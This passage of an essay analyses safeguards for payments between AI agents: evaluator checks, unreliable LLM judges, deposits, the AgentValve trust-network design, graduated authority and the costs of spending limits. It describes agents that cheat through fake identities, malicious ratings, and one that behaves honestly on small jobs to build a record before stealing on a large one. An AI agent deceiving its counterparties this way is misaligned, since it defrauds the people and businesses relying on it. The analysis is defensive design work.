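| A program, which only the evaluator can start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program, which the provider can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The scripts deliberately included misbehaving evaluators, so the first row doesn't estimate how often real evaluators misbehave. The results do show that an accurate check doesn't protect B unless B can start it.

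A program can't tell whether machines are "suited to the job", so A might use a language model as the evaluator. In the same survey, models judged 120 written answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. One of the stricter models, Qwen3.5 9B, approved 19 of the 72 answers that fell below the human standard and withheld approval from 19 of the 48 that met it. Requiring a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, to agree barely helped. Gemma also approved 17 of the 19 substandard answers, and the other two were blocked only because it gave no usable verdict.

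### Deposits

An evaluator with no deposit has only its future fees to lose, so one with a new identity may be cheap to bribe. To deter a bribe, the deposit *b* that each evaluator forfeits for a false approval has to satisfy

*b* > *g*/(*tq*)

where *g* is what the briber gains, *t* is the number of approvals needed and *q* is the chance that a false approval costs the evaluator its deposit. If B gains $500, one evaluator decides and *q* is 20 percent, the deposit has to exceed $2,500. With three evaluators who must all approve, each needs about $833. But a false verdict on subjective work may leave no proof. In that case *q* is close to zero, and no realistic deposit is large enough.

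A participant in the forum discussion of *ERC-8183* proposes that evaluators put down deposits that they can lose, and that they be drawn at random so the client can't choose a friendly one. The draw favours evaluators with larger deposits, so there is no point in creating many evaluators with small deposits, but rich evaluators get more of the work.

B can post a deposit too. If B deposits $500 and A receives it when misconduct is proved, A's exposure is zero for a theft it can prove from the bank's records. Its exposure is still $500 for a bad choice of machines that it can't prove was deliberate. Some systems destroy forfeited deposits instead of paying the victim. This may deter B, as the warrants deterred GPT-4o sellers, but it leaves A's exposure at $500.

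### AgentValve

With an ordinary cap, A has to decide each agent's limit. AgentValve, the payment system that Zhang and colleagues designed, calculates the limit from a network of past dealings. Each link from one agent to another has a capacity in money. Buyers create these links mainly by making purchases and rating them well. For example, a well-rated $5 purchase adds $5 to the capacity of the link from the buyer to the seller.

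To pay a stranger, A needs a route of links with enough capacity. Say A has a $10 link to X, and X has a $10 link to B. A wants to pay B $5. Software outside the blockchain finds the route, and a contract on the blockchain checks it, sends the $5 straight to B and reserves $5 of capacity on both links. No other payment can use that capacity until A rates the purchase.

- **Good rating.** The contract frees the capacity and creates a direct $5 link from A to B.
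- **Neutral rating, or none by the deadline.** The contract frees the capacity and changes nothing else.
- **Bad rating.** The contract destroys the reserved capacity, so both links shrink to $5.

For example, the honest agents in a market might have only two links to a group of cheats, worth $10 each. The cheats can create thousands of fake identities and give one another links worth $1,000, but every payment from an honest agent to any of the fakes still has to cross one of the two $10 links. Once honest agents have $20 in unrated payments to the group, the contract blocks the next one. If the victims give bad ratings, the two links disappear, and the honest agents have lost $20 in total, however many identities the cheats created.

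Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 fake identities, on artificial networks and one built from real Ethereum payments. The honest agents' exposure never exceeded the capacity of the links leading to the cheats. Exposure grew 10,000-fold under two simple scoring rules that gave each fake identity its own allowance. The result follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software implements it correctly.

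A payment over one direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in blockchain fees, and a route of eight links costs about $0.11 to $0.56 at the same prices. These fees are negligible for a $500 purchase but far too high for an agent buying a few cents' worth of data.

The $20 bound applies at any one moment and doesn't cap losses over time. If victims don't notice the fraud before the rating deadline, the contract frees the capacity and the cheats can steal another $20. With a one-week deadline, losses could reach $1,040 in a year. A longer deadline gives victims more time but also ties up honest agents' capacity for longer.

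Malicious buyers are a separate problem, because their bad ratings destroy links between honest agents. An attacker first needs a link into the honest part of the network, which it can get only by paying honest sellers. If a route can have at most *H* links, each dollar the attacker pays them lets it destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of honest capacity. With a limit of six links, $100 of payments could destroy up to $500 of capacity. Zhang and colleagues built a worst case that reached this bound. The attacker's net cost may be lower, since it receives what it bought and a seller might refund the money. An attacker can also block honest buyers without destroying capacity, by repeatedly reserving it and letting the deadline pass.

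Finally, a new network has no ratings to build links from. The designers therefore appoint agents called *TrustRoots* and give them the first links. A new seller pays a non-refundable fee and receives a link of the same value from a TrustRoot. A cheat that pays $50 for a $50 link and then steals $50 gains nothing, and splitting the fee among a thousand identities gives it no extra capacity. However, the proofs assume that every TrustRoot is honest.

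### Wider limits for better records

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "graduated authority" for giving agents with better records looser limits. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gives specific thresholds for personal AI agents. To send email, an agent needs a reputation of at least 0.7 and no incidents. To run code or call paid services, it needs at least 0.8 and a reserve in its budget. A verified incident demotes it automatically. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a promotion also needs a person's recorded approval, but a demotion doesn't. Requiring approval only for promotions is sensible, because a mistaken promotion could lead to the loss of the whole account, while a mistaken demotion is usually just inconvenient.

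*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) sets a level of autonomy for each skill, so a sales agent might assess potential customers freely but only draft contract terms. Legal commitments and large refunds stay restricted regardless of the agent's record. The paper does not specify how results should otherwise raise or lower an agent's level.

These designs mostly assume that one organisation runs the software that enforces the levels. When B belongs to another company, A's opinion of B has effect only to the extent that someone else enforces it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* therefore defines an agent's effective authority as the overlap between its internal level and what outsiders allow. If A would let B spend $5,000 but the bank's cap is $500, B can spend $500.

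Wider limits also increase what B can steal, and Gatta and colleagues showed that this can outweigh the future business a good record brings. AgentValve has the same weakness. B could do 100 honest $5 jobs for A, build up a $500 link and then steal $500. At a 4 percent profit margin, the honest jobs would have earned B's company $20. AgentValve limits theft in proportion to past business but doesn't make it unprofitable.

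A can reduce B's temptation to steal by setting the cap below what B would lose by stealing. In the earlier example, B earned $20 a week from A and valued that future business at $1,980, so stealing would cost it $2,000, including this week's $20. A cap below $2,000 therefore gives B a reason to stay honest, even if no other customer ever hears about the theft. If the cap were $5,000, B could gain more by stealing than it would lose from A, however good its record is. If B's company values future business less than A assumes, B may still steal, but A would lose less than $2,000.

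This rule allows wider limits only when the business itself grows. Raising the cap to $50,000 for one unusual purchase does not make B's future business worth more to B. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends having a person review new counterparties and unusual amounts, and letting routine payments through automatically. The review should catch an agent that behaves well on small jobs while waiting for a large one, if the reviewer considers the size of the payment as well as the agent's clean record.

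### Has the central enforcer come back?

Escrow contracts, evaluators and TrustRoots all have some authority over A and B, although advocates of reputation hoped to manage without a central authority. They can also become quite centralised. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports that every job on one marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol, settles through a single escrow contract, which deducts fees for the platform and the evaluator. The sample code for ERC-8183 lets an administrator replace the contract's code while the contract holds other people's money. The administrator can also raise the fees on jobs that clients have already funded, up to the whole payment.

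The best reply is that each of these bodies enforces one narrow rule, and that the parties can often choose which one to use.

| Enforcer | Rule | Who chooses it | Harm it could do to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | B spends at most $500 before midnight | A | Let B overspend, or freeze A's account |
| Seller | Only computing time, delivered to A | B, perhaps from A's list | Keep the money and deliver nothing |
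| Evaluator | Pay B or refund A | A, though B can decline the job | Pay B $500 for worthless work |
| TrustRoot | New sellers get capacity only if they pay | The network's designers | Vouch for cheats |

The reply works well for evaluators. A corrupt evaluator can misdirect the payments it handles, but it can't shut B out of all commerce, and A can name a different one next time. The reply works less well for TrustRoots, because A and B have to accept the designers' choice or join another network. The parties also have little choice if one marketplace has most of the customers. Narrow enforcers avoid much of the danger of a single worldwide authority, but only while the parties have real alternatives. They don't support the stronger claim that agents need no enforcers at all.

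### What the limits cost

Escrow and deposits tie up money. Suppose B does 19 jobs a week, pays $480 per job for machines and waits a week for approval. It then needs $9,120 in hand to earn $380 a week. A small company may not have that much.

Limits also block honest deals. If the only suitable machines cost $510, a $500 cap stops a purchase that A would have wanted. AgentValve currently blocks far more than this. In the network that Zhang and colleagues built from real payments, only 1.8 percent of the possible buyer–seller pairs had any route between them. They tried 100 payments between connected pairs, none larger than about $12. The links didn't have enough capacity for 44 of them, whatever route the software chose. With at most six links per route and four routes per payment, only 41 of the 100 went through. A $500 payment would need the combined capacity of about 40 typical links.

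Refusals should become rarer as a market grows. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, nearly every payment succeeded when it could use two routes of up to eight links. But those links were evenly spread. In the real network, removing the five most important of its 1,628 links disconnected 30 percent of the pairs that could previously reach each other.

Almost all of these schemes are harder on newcomers than on established agents. In AgentValve, a new seller that wants to receive $500 orders right away has to pay a nonrefundable $500 fee. It can instead start with a smaller fee and small jobs, but that takes time. Crapis and colleagues suggest an add-on for ERC-8183 that uses ERC-8004 data to block providers with low scores. Since anyone can fake those scores for a few cents, such a rule would probably stop more honest newcomers than cheats.

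Some harms can't be capped in dollars. A $500 spending limit doesn't stop B from selling A's customer list, and an expiring credential doesn't delete B's copy. Limiting the number of rows B can read helps somewhat, though leaking ten names could do serious damage if they are A's ten largest customers. Tomašev and colleagues mention ways to compute on encrypted data, which can be slow and computationally demanding. If B is only estimating the computing power for a sales campaign, it just needs to know how many customers A has, so A can send that number instead of the list.
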